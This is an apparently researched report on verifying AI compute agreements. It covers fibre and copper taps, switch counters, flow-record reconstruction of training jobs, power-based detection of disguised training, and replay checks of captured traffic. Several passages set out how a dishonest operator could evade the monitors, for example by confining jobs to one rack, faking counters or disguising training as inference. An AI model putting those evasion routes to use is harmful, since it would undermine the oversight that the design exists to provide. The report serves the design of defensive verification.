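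An ordinary transceiver can't read a copy that faint. Welch's proposal only requires receivers to work down to −4.5 dBm. Cankaya found a laboratory receiver that reached −9.7 dBm at this speed. That receiver could read the copy from a 90/10 split with 2.7 dB to spare if the laser were strong, but with a weak laser the copy would be 0.3 dB too faint. The copy from a 95/5 split would be 0.3 to 3.3 dB too faint, depending on the laser. Avalanche photodiodes, detectors that multiply the current the light produces, could make up the difference. They improve sensitivity by 5 to 8 dB, and manufacturers already use them in long-distance 400-gigabit transceivers.

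The next generation doubles the speed of each lane to 200 gigabits per second. Slides from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, explain that this is harder to receive because the receiver must respond to a wider range of frequencies, which lets in more noise. The best result Cankaya found at this speed is −4.8 dBm, so the receiver needs about three times as much light as before. The copy from a 90/10 split would be too weak by 2.2 to 5.2 dB, and the copy from a 95/5 split by 5.2 to 8.2 dB.

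The live link is affected much less. *Baseline proposals for 200G/L PMD 500 m and 2 km objectives* (Welch, Ingham and colleagues, 2023) keeps the loss budgets at 3 and 4 dB and sets a sensitivity of −4.0 dBm for 2-kilometre links, only half a decibel less demanding than before. The best laboratory receiver beat the standard by about 5 dB at the old speed, a margin that a monitor could exploit, but the margin is less than 1 dB at the new speed.

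Cankaya expects that monitors will need to amplify the light at 200 gigabits per lane. Suitable amplifiers exist for single-mode fibre, but they add noise, and it is still unclear whether the signal would remain readable. So an inspector who installs splitters now might have to replace the equipment behind them when the operator upgrades the network, even though the splitters still work.

### Copper links inside racks

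Copper is cheaper over distances up to a few metres, and it carries most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. The optical splitter has no copper equivalent. At 224 gigabits per second per lane, a copper link can lose up to 45 dB, leaving only about one part in 30,000 of the signal's power. The receiving chip has to reconstruct the data with heavy signal processing, and any tap would have to do the same and then send on a clean copy.

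Cankaya considers two places where the data already exists in clean digital form. One is the switch chip, such as NVIDIA's NVSwitch, through which the GPUs in a rack exchange data. A modified switch chip could copy a sample of the traffic to a separate port without delaying the original. This would take little extra circuitry, but only the manufacturer could add it.

The other is a retimer, a small chip that cleans up a signal partway along a link and sends it on. Standard retimers give no outside access to the data, so their makers would also have to change the design. They add delay too, about 60 nanoseconds each in current models and probably more at higher speeds.

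That delay may be tolerable. In Llama 3, each new token requires 252 exchanges among the chips that share the layers. If every exchange passed through four retimers, the total added delay would be about 60 microseconds, compared with at least 10 milliseconds for the whole pass through the model. The bigger obstacle is that the manufacturers would have to cooperate. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before production could begin, even in the best case. An inspector would also have to trust the modified chip, whereas an optical splitter is simple enough to inspect.

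### Google's two-way fibres

The optical links in Google's TPU pods are also difficult to tap, because they carry light both ways through the same fibre at the same wavelength. A normal link uses a separate fibre for each direction. In Google's links, a component called a circulator separates the two directions at each end. The fibres run through optical circuit switches, which redirect light from one fibre to another without converting it to electrical signals. Using one fibre for both directions halves the number of these switches that Google needs.

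Circulators and optical switches absorb light, so little of the loss budget remains for a splitter. Precision OT lists a tap for single-fibre links, so two-way traffic alone might not rule one out, but that model's 70/30 split can weaken the live signal by 2.4 dB. Google could convert its pods to separate fibres for each direction, but according to Cankaya it would lose the saving in optical switches, unless faster transceivers allowed it to use fewer links.

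### How large a job can stay out of reach

These blind spots matter more as the groups of chips they cover grow. The table shows how long groups of different sizes would need to match the Llama 3 training run if each chip worked as fast as Meta's did. If a run were confined to one such group, its traffic would never cross the links to other groups.

| Group of chips | Size | Time to match the Llama 3 training run |
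|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA NVL72 rack | 72 | 42 years |
| Cankaya's example unit | 256 | 12 years |
| Planned NVIDIA NVL576 system | 576 | 5 years |
| Pod in Meta's Llama 3 cluster | 3,072 | 1 year |
| Google TPU pod | about 9,000 | 4 months |

Newer chips are faster, which shortens all of these times. So a TPU pod could complete a run of this size well within the time a developer would normally spend on one.

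A single rack cannot yet train a frontier model. Cankaya argued in April 2026 that one NVL576 system could train what was then a frontier model. To match the Llama 3 run in one year, each of its chips would have to be about five times as fast as Meta's were in 2024. That is plausible for a much newer generation, but the largest training runs have also grown since 2024, so the claim seems more convincing for a model like Llama 3 than for the most advanced ones. Memory would not be the limit, since Cankaya cites about 150 terabytes for the system and Llama 3's weights take up 0.8 terabytes.

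A rack too small for a complete training run can still hide much of the run's traffic. Each copy of the Llama 3 model occupied 128 GPUs with a combined memory of about 10 terabytes. An NVL72 rack has 13.5 terabytes, so a complete copy might fit inside one, along with all of its tensor and pipeline traffic. Copies in different racks would still have to combine their gradients over optical links. An inspector tapping those links could therefore miss nearly all the detail of the computation and still capture the gradient exchange, which best distinguishes training from inference. Inference is easier to hide in such a rack because separate copies have no gradients to combine.

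### Choosing where to put the taps

Taps at one level of the network capture only the traffic that passes through that level. Lower levels offer more detail but have more links, and those links are harder to tap.

| Location | What an inspector could capture | What the inspector would miss | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the rack | Tensor-parallel traffic, about nine tenths of all bytes in the Llama 3 run | Work that stays within one chip | Mostly copper; needs help from chip makers |
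| Within a pod, above the racks | Pipeline traffic, gradients, and KV cache moving between racks | Jobs that fit into one rack | Depends on the fibre; hard in TPU pods |
| Between pods | Gradients from jobs that span several pods | Jobs that fit into one pod | Mostly single-mode fibre; the easiest part of the compute network |
| Storage network | Datasets and models that the chips load, and checkpoints they save | The computation itself | Traffic comes in bursts; needs at least one single-mode hop |

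Taps can reveal a large job even if they miss most of its traffic. Meta's Llama 3 run used 128 copies of the model spread over at least six pods. If the ring for combining gradients passed through all the copies in one pod before moving on to the next, only 6 of its 128 hops crossed between pods, and taps there would have captured about 0.3% of the run's total traffic. That is still almost 19 terabits per second of gradients and updated weights, which an inspector would easily have noticed.

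If Meta had run the job more slowly inside one pod, those taps would have captured nothing, leaving only the storage network and the external links to monitor. A new training run still has to read in data, and the finished model's 810 gigabytes of weights have to leave the chips unless the operator keeps using the model on them. Storage taps are less useful against misuse of a model that is already loaded. Cankaya notes that they can help detect undeclared models but not additional, secret use of declared ones.

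In all these cases, the inspector needs to know that no cable bypasses the taps. Physically separate networks make this easier because the inspector can check where each cable goes instead of relying on the addresses in the data. Cankaya also suggests putting several taps along the same path to detect traffic that takes an unexpected route.

### Too much data to record

Cankaya calculates the capacity between pods for a unit of 256 GPUs. It has eight switches with 64 ports each for this traffic, and each port runs at 400 gigabits per second:

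**8 × 64 × 400 Gb/s = 204,800 Gb/s, or about 205 terabits per second**

A unit of 256 chips can carry at most 25.6 terabytes of traffic every second. At that rate, its traffic would fill the 240-petabyte storage system behind Meta's whole cluster of 24,000 GPUs in 2.6 hours. At the Llama 3 average of about 35 gigabits per second per chip, the same 256 chips would still fill it in two and a half days.

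Tapping just some of the links would reduce the volume, but an operator who knew which links had no taps could use those. Cankaya's solution is to fit splitters to every link and record only one link at a time:

1. Each link has splitters, and the monitor fibres all lead to an optical selector.
2. The selector picks a link at random and connects its fibre to a receiver. The light from the others goes nowhere.
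3. A bank of programmable chips records a short sample of the data with a time stamp.
4. The selector moves on to another random link.

If all 512 ports are in use and half of them face outwards, the unit has 256 links to tap. At full speed, a single link carries 0.4% of the total traffic, counting both directions. Cankaya proposes recording only 0.01% of the traffic, or about 20 gigabits per second, so the equipment would ignore most of what it receives even from the selected link. If the selector changed links every second, each link would be selected about once every four minutes.

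The operator can't tell in advance which data the inspector will capture, so any transfer might end up in a sample. The chance of catching a violation depends on how much undeclared work there is and how the inspector checks the samples.

Nobody seems to have built this for an AI cluster, and some parts of the design are unsettled. Cankaya counts one monitor fibre per link in the estimate, but a DR4 link splits its data among four fibres in each direction, so the selector would have to switch several fibres together. Transceivers such as the FR4 type that Welch and colleagues describe would simplify this by sending the four lanes down a single fibre in different colours, but the monitor would then have to separate the colours. The selector also absorbs some light, and the margins given above for the weak monitor signal don't include that loss. Cankaya lists both the division among fibres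 and the need for a more scalable selector as open problems.

Storage traffic is easier to record because the links are busy only in short bursts. Several units can share recording equipment, as long as they don't all load or save large amounts at once. The inspector could use the taps to check that the operator staggers these transfers. The full data would still be too large for the inspector to keep, but Cankaya expects the equipment could hash all of it while the operator stores the originals.

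### Counters in the operator's own switches

The cheapest way to measure traffic is to read the byte and packet counts that network switches already keep for each port, which requires no new hardware. Operators collect these counts to find faults and overloaded links. NVIDIA's hardware keeps similar counts for NVLink, so this method can also cover copper links that nobody can currently tap.

Another advantage of counters over random selection is that they measure every link all the time. An inspector could add up the traffic between each pair of pods and compare it with what the declared job should produce. The comparison could be fairly precise because training traffic is so predictable. How much of a job's rhythm the inspector could see depends on how often the operator reads the counters.

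A byte count contains none of the data, so the inspector can't use it to check whether the traffic came from the declared model. Some switches can also copy traffic from one port to another (port mirroring). Siemon warns that this can slow the network and that the copied data may not meet the standards for forensic evidence.

The more serious problem is that the operator controls the switches and the software that reads them. An operator willing to lie in the declaration could also change the counters to match it. Comparing the counters at the two ends of a cable would expose a careless change, but not one made consistently at both ends. Counters alone would therefore be weak evidence for a state that suspects its rival of cheating.

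Counters would be more useful combined with taps. An inspector could collect counter readings from the whole cluster and use the splitters to measure the real volume on a few randomly chosen links. False readings on those links would show up as a mismatch, provided the operator had to submit the readings before learning which links the inspector had chosen. This check would not cover copper links, because the inspector has no independent measurement to compare with their counters.

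## Telling training from inference by traffic patterns alone

An inspector can learn a lot from a link's metadata without reading the data itself. The metadata shows which chips send data to which others, how much, and when, like the list of calls on a telephone bill. Operators would probably share it more readily than the traffic itself, because it contains no weights, training data or prompts. It also remains useful when the contents are encrypted, as long as the inspector can still read the addresses.

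Engineers can already reconstruct a training job in detail from traffic records, but it is less clear whether an inspector could use them to tell training from inference. Nobody seems to have published a test of this on a large cluster's network, even with an honest operator. The best evidence about dishonest operators comes from measurements of electrical power.

### From flow records to a training job

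A flow is a series of data packets from one sender to one receiver. A flow record lists the flow's start time, duration and size, the two addresses, and the switches it passed through. A record might show that GPU 17 sent 50 megabytes to GPU 145 in one millisecond.

Jiang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *LLMPrism*, describe software that reconstructs training jobs from flow records. Their platform rents out GPUs to teams that keep the details of their jobs private, so its engineers had trouble finding out why a job was slow. The switches could already copy parts of the packets to a monitoring server, so the software needed no new hardware. It works in four steps:

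1. **Group the chips into jobs.** Two GPUs that exchange data belong to the same group, and groups that share a GPU merge. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so one job can look like several groups. In the Llama 3 layout, for instance, the eight GPUs of a server would appear to belong to eight different groups. The software therefore merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers, for which it needs a map of the cluster.
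2. **Find the repeating step.** The gaps between flows are short within a training step and longer between steps. For each pair of GPUs, a statistical method estimates after every flow how likely it is that the pattern has just changed. If the probability exceeds 95%, the software marks a boundary between steps.
3. **Infer the parallelism.** Pipeline transfers between two GPUs all have the same size. Gradient synchronisation moves more data, usually in flows of several sizes. The software labels a pair as pipeline parallelism if it typically finds only one flow size per step, and as data parallelism otherwise. It then corrects some of its mistakes: if GPU A synchronises with B, and B with C, then A and C must also belong to the same data-parallel group.
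4. **Reconstruct the timeline.** Each step ends with a gradient synchronisation, so the end of that traffic marks the end of the step. The software treats the gaps between transfers as computing time.

An inspector would need a fifth step, labelling the job as training or inference. Jiang and colleagues didn't need this step because they built their software for a training platform. A natural rule would be to label a job as training if the same chips repeat the same exchanges in a steady cycle, and each cycle ends with a synchronisation between copies of the model, which ordinary inference doesn't need.

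### How well the reconstruction works

On a cluster of 2,880 GPUs, the software found 19 separate jobs from one minute of records, and the teams that ran them confirmed the result. Jiang and colleagues then tested it on five jobs of 1,024 GPUs each whose true configuration they knew. It labelled every communicating pair correctly from one minute of data. Without the correction at the end of step 3, it labelled 96% correctly from one minute and 99.6% from ten. For another job of 1,024 GPUs, the reconstructed timeline differed from the training software's log by at most 0.3%.

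These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable. The platform's owner controlled the switches and knew which GPUs were in which server, and nobody was trying to mislead the software. Jiang and colleagues also did not test inference.

If the software were used on an inference system, it would still label every pair as pipeline or data parallelism, because those are its only categories. It might well label KV cache transfers as data parallelism, since their sizes vary with the length of the prompt. If each machine that processes prompts sends caches to several machines that generate tokens, the software would group the whole serving system into one large job. Even in training, it would mislabel the all-to-all traffic that mixture-of-experts models send between servers, which fits neither category.

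How long chips keep the same partners may be a better clue, since in training they usually keep them for the whole run. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* reports that in Alibaba's production data, the least busy token-generating machine in a group changed from one five-minute period to the next 42% of the time. A system that sends new work to the least busy machine would therefore change partners often. But inference operators also have a reason to keep partners fixed, since a conversation that stays on one machine doesn't need its cache moved. In a simulation of such a system, the cache was missing from the machine that needed it in only 7.6% of conversational turns. Stable partners are therefore weak evidence of training, weaker than frequent changes are of inference.

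Links inside a server also provide some evidence that workloads leave recognisable traces in traffic. *NVBleed* (Zhang et al., 2025) showed that delays and performance counters on NVLink can reveal which of 18 scientific and deep-learning applications is running. However, the measuring software ran on the same machine as the application, with access that a network tap doesn't provide, and the aim was to recognise particular applications, not to separate training from inference.

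### How complete and detailed the records must be

Byte counters alone are not enough to tell training from inference. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a cluster that one organisation uses to develop language models. Its engineers couldn't tell how much of a pod's traffic came from a particular job, because the switches counted all jobs' traffic together. During one measurement, a second job on six servers inflated the totals. The monitoring system also took readings only once a minute, which is not often enough to show the bursts within a training step.

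*NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) describes newer switches that record far more detail and can show how the data rate varies from one microsecond to the next. In a tightly coordinated exchange, the chips send a series of messages of a few megabytes each, and after every message they all wait for the slowest. A healthy chip therefore either sends at full speed or sends nothing. Engineers use this pattern to find slow machines, and an inspector could use it to recognise a coordinated exchange. The pattern wouldn't distinguish training from inference, because chips that share a model during inference also coordinate their exchanges.

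The inspector needs much less detail to find the training step. A step of the Llama 3 run took about six seconds, so one traffic reading per second would show the cycle clearly.

Covering the whole network is harder. Cankaya's random selection of links would record each one for only about a second every four minutes, too briefly to capture a whole Llama 3 step. An inspector could work out which chips belong together only by piecing together fragments over a long time. Jiang and colleagues got records for the whole network from its switches. An inspector who doesn't trust the operator would have to install many more monitors, or accept the operator's flow records and spot-check them with taps, as with the switch counters.

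### Why an operator might be able to hide the differences

Scher and Thiergart list several ways in which training and inference might differ when seen from outside, and they call these differences speculative. Five of them concern the network or the size of the job:

| Difference | Why it might reveal training | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data rate between servers | Training shares gradients among thousands of chips, while efficient inference needs dozens to a few hundred well-connected chips | New methods of distributed training may need far less data |
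| Simultaneous changes on many chips | Chips start a run together and save checkpoints together | An operator could probably hide this with little loss of speed |
| Direction of traffic | Only training sends gradients back through the layers | Enforcing one-way traffic probably requires custom equipment |
| Traffic within a server | It may show which kinds of parallelism the job uses | Inference also benefits from dividing work within a server |
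| Number of chips | Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days | A state could divide one run into jobs that look small |

They worry most that the operator may be a state with a large budget. They suggest that an operator might make training look like inference by running it 20% slower, a slowdown that a state determined to cheat could easily accept. They are most optimistic about capping the data rate between groups of chips, which enforces a limit instead of relying on pattern recognition.

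Scher and Thiergart also propose a way to make classification harder to fool. The operator would temporarily let an inspector see the code while the chips run their usual, permitted work, and the inspector would record the chips' power draw, network activity or other outward signs. Later, without access to the code, the inspector would check whether the chips still behave the same way. To hide training, the operator would then have to imitate the specific work it had declared, which is harder than just looking unlike training. Scher and Thiergart did not know how stable these signatures would be over time.

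### What power measurements have achieved

Several studies in 2026 tested classification with signals other than network traffic, and all of them included operators who try to hide training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*) tried to detect disguised training by reading nine counters inside the GPU once per second, including power, temperature and memory use. The method works only if the operator can't falsify the counters. They collected 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU and repeatedly improved both the disguises and the detector. The detector caught all the disguised jobs that ran across several GPUs at rates of at least 99.6%. The researchers attribute this partly to traffic between the GPUs, but none of the nine counters measures NVLink traffic, so the result is weak evidence about network monitoring.

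An inspector who uses an external sensor doesn't need to trust the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one NVIDIA H200 GPU. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work in five-second traces. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights. A network tap can't detect the update directly because it happens inside the chip.

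Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data centre and looked for the rhythm of the training steps, which is close to what an inspector would do with flow records. They found that the rhythm is hard to follow because real steps speed up and slow down, for instance when one GPU overheats and the others have to wait for it. A test for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady, but only 59% when it drifted slightly. A method that followed the drift detected at least 96% in all cases. It searched only for steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so an inspector would have to widen the search to find a run like Llama 3.

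A rhythm also doesn't prove that a job is training. Kimpson and colleagues point out that other loads with a similar cycle would set off their detector. A network classifier would have the same problem, because a weather simulation, for example, can repeat the same exchange between the same chips at every time step.

The fourth study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), tested the signature approach that Scher and Thiergart proposed and produced the best results against disguised training.

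| Study | Signal | Inference tested? | Disguised training tested? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | Network flow records | No | No | Every pair of GPUs labelled correctly in five large jobs |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the GPU | Yes | Yes, 20 types | 98.2% accuracy overall; 43–87% detection for the hardest new disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply current of one GPU | Yes | Yes, 4 types | 97% accuracy without disguises; 48–88% detection for the hardest disguise, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
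| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole data centre (simulated) | Yes | Yes, 8 types | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected, with 1% false alarms |
| Kimpson | Supply current of one GPU | Yes | Yes, 5 types | At least 99.9% of five-second windows of training flagged |

These studies also give a first estimate of the overhead that disguises add. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69% compared with ordinary training of the full model, and their improved detector still caught three of them at least 99% of the time. In the simulations of Kimpson and colleagues, one of eight disguises worked, and only in an extreme form. In small training experiments, that disguise required 93% to 267% more computation to reach the same result. The estimate of 20% therefore looks too low for power measurements. A state might still accept the higher overhead, and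 nobody has measured the overhead of disguising network traffic.

### The signature test on supply current

Kimpson also used a probe to record the current in a single H200 GPU during 23.4 hours of work with a small language model of 168 million weights. The declared work consisted of processing prompts, generating tokens and idling. A statistical model learned what the current looks like during this work, without any examples of training, and flagged anything different.

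The five disguises included alternating training with inference, running both at the same time, and changing the timing or power of training. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor, which raised an alarm when three of five successive windows looked suspicious. The recordings contained 188 usable episodes in which training alternated with inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

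However, the disguises did not adapt to the detector. Kimpson also didn't test combining a lot of inference with occasional updates to a small set of added weights, the kind of disguise that had worked best in the earlier studies.

An alarm also means only that the GPU is doing something undeclared. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. Alarms would be useful under a rule that requires operators to declare everything, but an inspector couldn't tell from them whether the undeclared work is training.

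The monitor depends on its recordings of declared work. When Kimpson left idling out of them, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly while the GPU was idle. An inspector would notice that mistake, but training in the recordings is more dangerous because it can go unnoticed. When the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold included 90 seconds of training, the monitor missed all the training in one of the disguised runs, and there were no extra false alarms to reveal the problem. The inspector therefore has to make sure that no training takes place during the recordings, and test the monitor afterwards with known examples of hidden training.

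Recordings from one day were also not enough. In a small additional test, a model that learned from a few minutes of token generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### What this means for network data

The experiment makes the signature approach more plausible for network traffic, but the detection rate doesn't carry over. Kimpson measured a single GPU, so there was no traffic between chips to study. The AI model in the experiment was also about 2,400 times smaller than the largest Llama 3 model.

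Almost everything a chip does affects its current, including work that a network tap would miss because it never leaves the chip or the rack. But a probe on one GPU can't show which other GPUs are working on the same job. Flow records show this directly, and can also show the synchronisation between copies of a model. To hide training from both sensors, an operator would have to disguise the current and the traffic at the same time. That should be harder than disguising either one, though none of these studies tested it.

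Recording a signature would probably be easier for declared training than for inference. Li and colleagues could predict the traffic of a training job from its configuration, so an inspector might not need a long recording. Inference traffic depends on how many users there are and what they ask. An operator that serves many models would have to record each one at quiet and busy times, and again whenever the software changes. An inspector who allowed for too much variation might miss hidden training, while one who allowed for too little would get false alarms from ordinary changes in demand.

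### How many false alarms to expect

A monitor with one false alarm every 8.8 hours produces about 2.7 per day. An inspector with 10,000 such units, each monitored independently, would therefore face

**10,000 × 24 / 8.8 ≈ 27,000 false alarms per day**

If each alarm took one hour to resolve, the work would occupy 3,400 people for eight hours a day. If 10 of the units were hiding training and each raised one alarm a day, only about one alarm in 2,700 would be genuine, even though the monitor missed none of them.

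The true rate of false alarms could be much higher or lower. The only false alarm in Kimpson's experiment came during 8.35 hours of idling. The rest of the declared work, less than half an hour of token generation, produced none, but with so little data, the true rate during token generation could still be as high as 6.3 per hour. At that rate, 10,000 units generating tokens all day would produce 1.5 million false alarms. Nobody has measured the corresponding rate for network traffic.

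Inspectors could reduce the number of false alarms by looking at alarms together. A training job on 1,000 chips should set off alarms on most of them within seconds, while independent false alarms would be scattered, with about three among the 10,000 units in any ten-second period. But a software update or a new model could change the behaviour of thousands of chips at once, and the resulting false alarms would look much like the start of a training run.

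Another option is to monitor groups of chips. Network data suits this approach because the traffic shows which chips work together. If 10,000 chips formed 39 groups of about 256, and each group raised false alarms at the same rate as Kimpson's single GPU, there would be about 100 false alarms a day. It is unclear whether a group would raise as few false alarms as a single chip.

Inspectors could also collect evidence for longer before raising an alarm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If 10,000 monitors each made one such decision a day, they would raise about ten false alarms a day. This approach works well for large training runs because they last for weeks, but it would be less useful against short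 jobs.

An alarm from any of these methods can only be the start of an investigation. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which may have an innocent explanation but must be investigated. An inspector could ask the operator what the chips were doing and compare the answer with the content of the traffic. The equipment would have to save samples of the traffic continuously, because the shortest episode in the experiment lasted only about five seconds and the relevant data might be gone if recording started only after an alarm.

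## Checking captured traffic against the operator's declaration

Once a tap has saved a sample of the traffic, a computer that both sides trust can repeat the piece of declared work that should have produced it. If the output matches the sample, the declaration was accurate for that piece.

### From declaration to replay

The check depends on hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, 32 bytes long for SHA3-256, the function Cankaya suggests. Changing a single bit of the data gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash. An operator can therefore hand over a hash without revealing the data, but can't swap the data afterwards.

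In Cankaya's tap design, the check has five steps:

1. **Declare.** The operator submits its declaration.
2. **Capture.** The tap copies a sample of the traffic and notes the time.
3. **Commit.** The tap hashes the sample, signs the hash and adds it to a log. The operator keeps the original data, or enough information to reconstruct it.
4. **Challenge.** At any later time, the inspector picks entries from the log at random.
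5. **Replay.** The operator supplies the original data for those entries to a trusted cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have secured. The cluster checks the data against the hashes, runs the relevant part of the declared work again and compares the results.

Ideally, as Scher and Thiergart suggest, the trusted cluster would report only whether the declaration is correct.

The operator has to commit to its declaration before it sees the hashes of the sampled traffic. Cankaya's design lets the operator see every hash that leaves the tap, to make sure that nothing else leaves with it. An operator with its own copy of the traffic could work out from the hashes which transfers the tap had sampled. If it could still change the declaration, it could describe those transfers truthfully and leave out the rest.

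Network equipment wraps data in headers that contain addresses, sequence numbers and sometimes random values. Operators rarely keep these headers, so they couldn't later reproduce a hash of the headers and data together. To avoid this, the tap can hash the data alone, or the inspector can store the headers, which Cankaya estimates would roughly triple the storage the inspector needs.

In a later system overview, Cankaya describes several ways a challenge can fail. An operator who can't supply data that matches the hash fails outright. If the data matches but the replay gives a different result, the declaration may be false, the operator may have recorded the wrong technical details, or something may have broken. Each side has its own computer in the trusted cluster, and no result leaves the facility if the two computers disagree. A disagreement or a failed replay would lead to an investigation,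 but Cankaya doesn't specify how the parties should conduct it.

### Recording programs as well as data

Baker and colleagues sketch a more ambitious version, with taps at every chip, or at least at every server, that log random samples of everything that goes in or out. This includes kernels, the small programs that tell a chip which calculations to perform. The trusted cluster would re-run some of the kernels to confirm that they do what the inspector thinks. It would then compare the kernels, the data and the declaration to establish that the chips ran only the declared code.

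Baker and colleagues call this last comparison an unsolved problem. An inspector could derive the kernels and data that the declared code should produce and look for differences. Alternatively, the inspector could try to reconstruct the code from the captured kernels.

Cankaya's design only checks whether the declared work produces the sampled data, without reconstructing the program. Taps between pods wouldn't capture kernels anyway, because a chip normally receives them from the main processor in its own server. This simpler design suits optical taps, but the inspector learns nothing directly about code that sends no data over the tapped links. Taps at every chip could reveal such code, but they are the hardest to build.

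### One gradient tensor through the check

A tensor is a block of numbers, such as the activations of a sequence or part of a gradient. Suppose a tap captured a gradient tensor from Meta's Llama 3 training run. Each chip's gradient took up 12.6 gigabytes in four-byte values, and a ring of 128 copies of the model would cut it into chunks of about 99 megabytes, or about 25 million numbers each.

An inspector can't tell where captured numbers came from by looking at the numbers alone. Cankaya therefore wants the operator's software to label each transfer with the job, tensor type, layer and training step. For inference data, the label would also give the position in the text. Without labels, the trusted cluster would have to search all the intermediate results of a replay for the matching one. The inspector doesn't need to trust the operator's labels, since a false label should lead to a mismatch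 between the captured data and the replay.

Each round of the reduce-scatter phase adds another copy's gradient to a chunk, so the label also has to show which copies' gradients the chunk already includes.

To check a chunk from the first round, which contains the gradient of a single copy, the trusted cluster would:

1. load the model's weights as they stood at the start of the training step;
2. load the 16 text sequences that this copy processed in that step, according to the declaration;
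3. run the forward and backward passes;
4. pick out the labelled part of the gradient and compare it with the captured numbers.

The passes take about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, as many as one of Meta's chips performed in 13 minutes. Getting the right weights may take much more computation. If the operator saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, an interval Cankaya mentions as an example, the cluster would have to repeat 50 steps on average to reach the right step. Each step involves all 128 copies, so this would multiply the work by about 6,400.

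The comparison can expose a false declaration because the 25 million numbers depend on the model's weights and on every text in the batch. If an operator secretly trained a different model and labelled its gradient as part of the declared job, the replay would produce different numbers. It would be practically impossible for the operator to find training data to declare that produced the same numbers, so Cankaya treats such tensors as effectively unique. Similarly, in inference, a single piece of KV cache can identify the processing of tens of thousands of tokens.

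That argument assumes that the declared code is ordinary training code. Baker and colleagues separate two requirements: running the declared work must reproduce the claimed results, and it must be impractical to produce such a declaration without doing the work. Replay tests only the first. For instance, a dishonest operator might declare code that copies in precomputed values where it should calculate a gradient, and the replay would copy them too. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the code for such tricks, requiring random starting weights and a random order of training data, and testing whether the model has memorised its most recent data. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and new attacks could get round them.

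### How many samples an inspector needs

Let f be the share of samples that come from undeclared work, and q the probability that the check recognises such a sample. A single sample then exposes the operator with probability fq and misses with probability 1 − fq. The chance that n independent samples all miss is (1 − fq)ⁿ, so

**probability of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ**

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for records of external traffic. If the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record. This calculation assumes that the check recognises every false record it examines. If it recognised only half of them, the chance would fall to about 80%.

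The table shows roughly how many samples would give a 95% chance of detection.

| Undeclared share of samples | Check recognises all | Check recognises half | Check recognises a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 600 | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 300,000 |

These numbers don't depend on the total amount of traffic, so recording 0.01% of it can be enough. But hiding the same share of the computing hides more work in a larger cluster. For example, 0.1% is one chip's worth in a cluster of 1,000 chips and 100 chips' worth in a cluster of 100,000.

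Replaying traffic could take much more computation than capturing it. For the Llama 3 run, 3,200 chunks from random rounds of the reduce-scatter phase would each contain the gradients of 64 model copies on average. Recomputing them would take about 0.2% of the whole run's computation if the right weights were available, but about 17% if the trusted cluster had to start from checkpoints 100 steps apart. The inspector could avoid most of this extra computation by issuing challenges quickly, while the operator still has the weights from the relevant steps. Saving the weights at every step for ten minutes would take up about 80 terabytes, a small amount for Meta's storage system.

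The formula also rests on assumptions that can fail:

- **The share of samples reflects the share of work.** If undeclared work takes up 1% of the computing but sends only a tenth as much data as the declared work, it will make up only about 0.1% of the samples. Work that stays inside one rack may never appear at all.
- **The samples are independent.** Suppose that the operator does undeclared work for one hour in every thousand. If the inspector takes 3,200 samples at separate random times, the probability of catching it is 96%. If the samples come from 32 short sessions of 100 samples each, it is only about 3%.
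- **The operator can't predict or influence the selection.** Otherwise it could do the undeclared work when no tap is recording.
- **Honest work passes the check.** If 0.1% of honest samples failed for technical reasons, 3,200 challenges would produce about three false alarms, as many as the genuine ones expected in the published example.

Cankaya considers the difficulty of telling errors from cheating a serious threat to the whole system. An operator could cheat with little risk if inspectors accepted every mismatch as a malfunction, but treating every malfunction as cheating would soon destroy the agreement. Small numerical differences make the problem worse because they occur even when everything works.

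### Why a replay gives slightly different numbers

AI chips store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the resulting 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

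A chip adds up thousands of products for each number it calculates, and several things can change the order:

- **Batch size.** Inference software processes several users' requests together. For different numbers of requests, it may choose different kernels or divide the calculation differently.
- **Kernels and software versions.** Two kernels that perform the same calculation may add the terms in different orders.
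- **Hardware.** Different types of chip group additions differently.
- **Communication.** Chips that share a layer combine partial sums, so the way engineers divide the model matters. In training, the result also depends on the order in which a ring or a tree adds the gradients.

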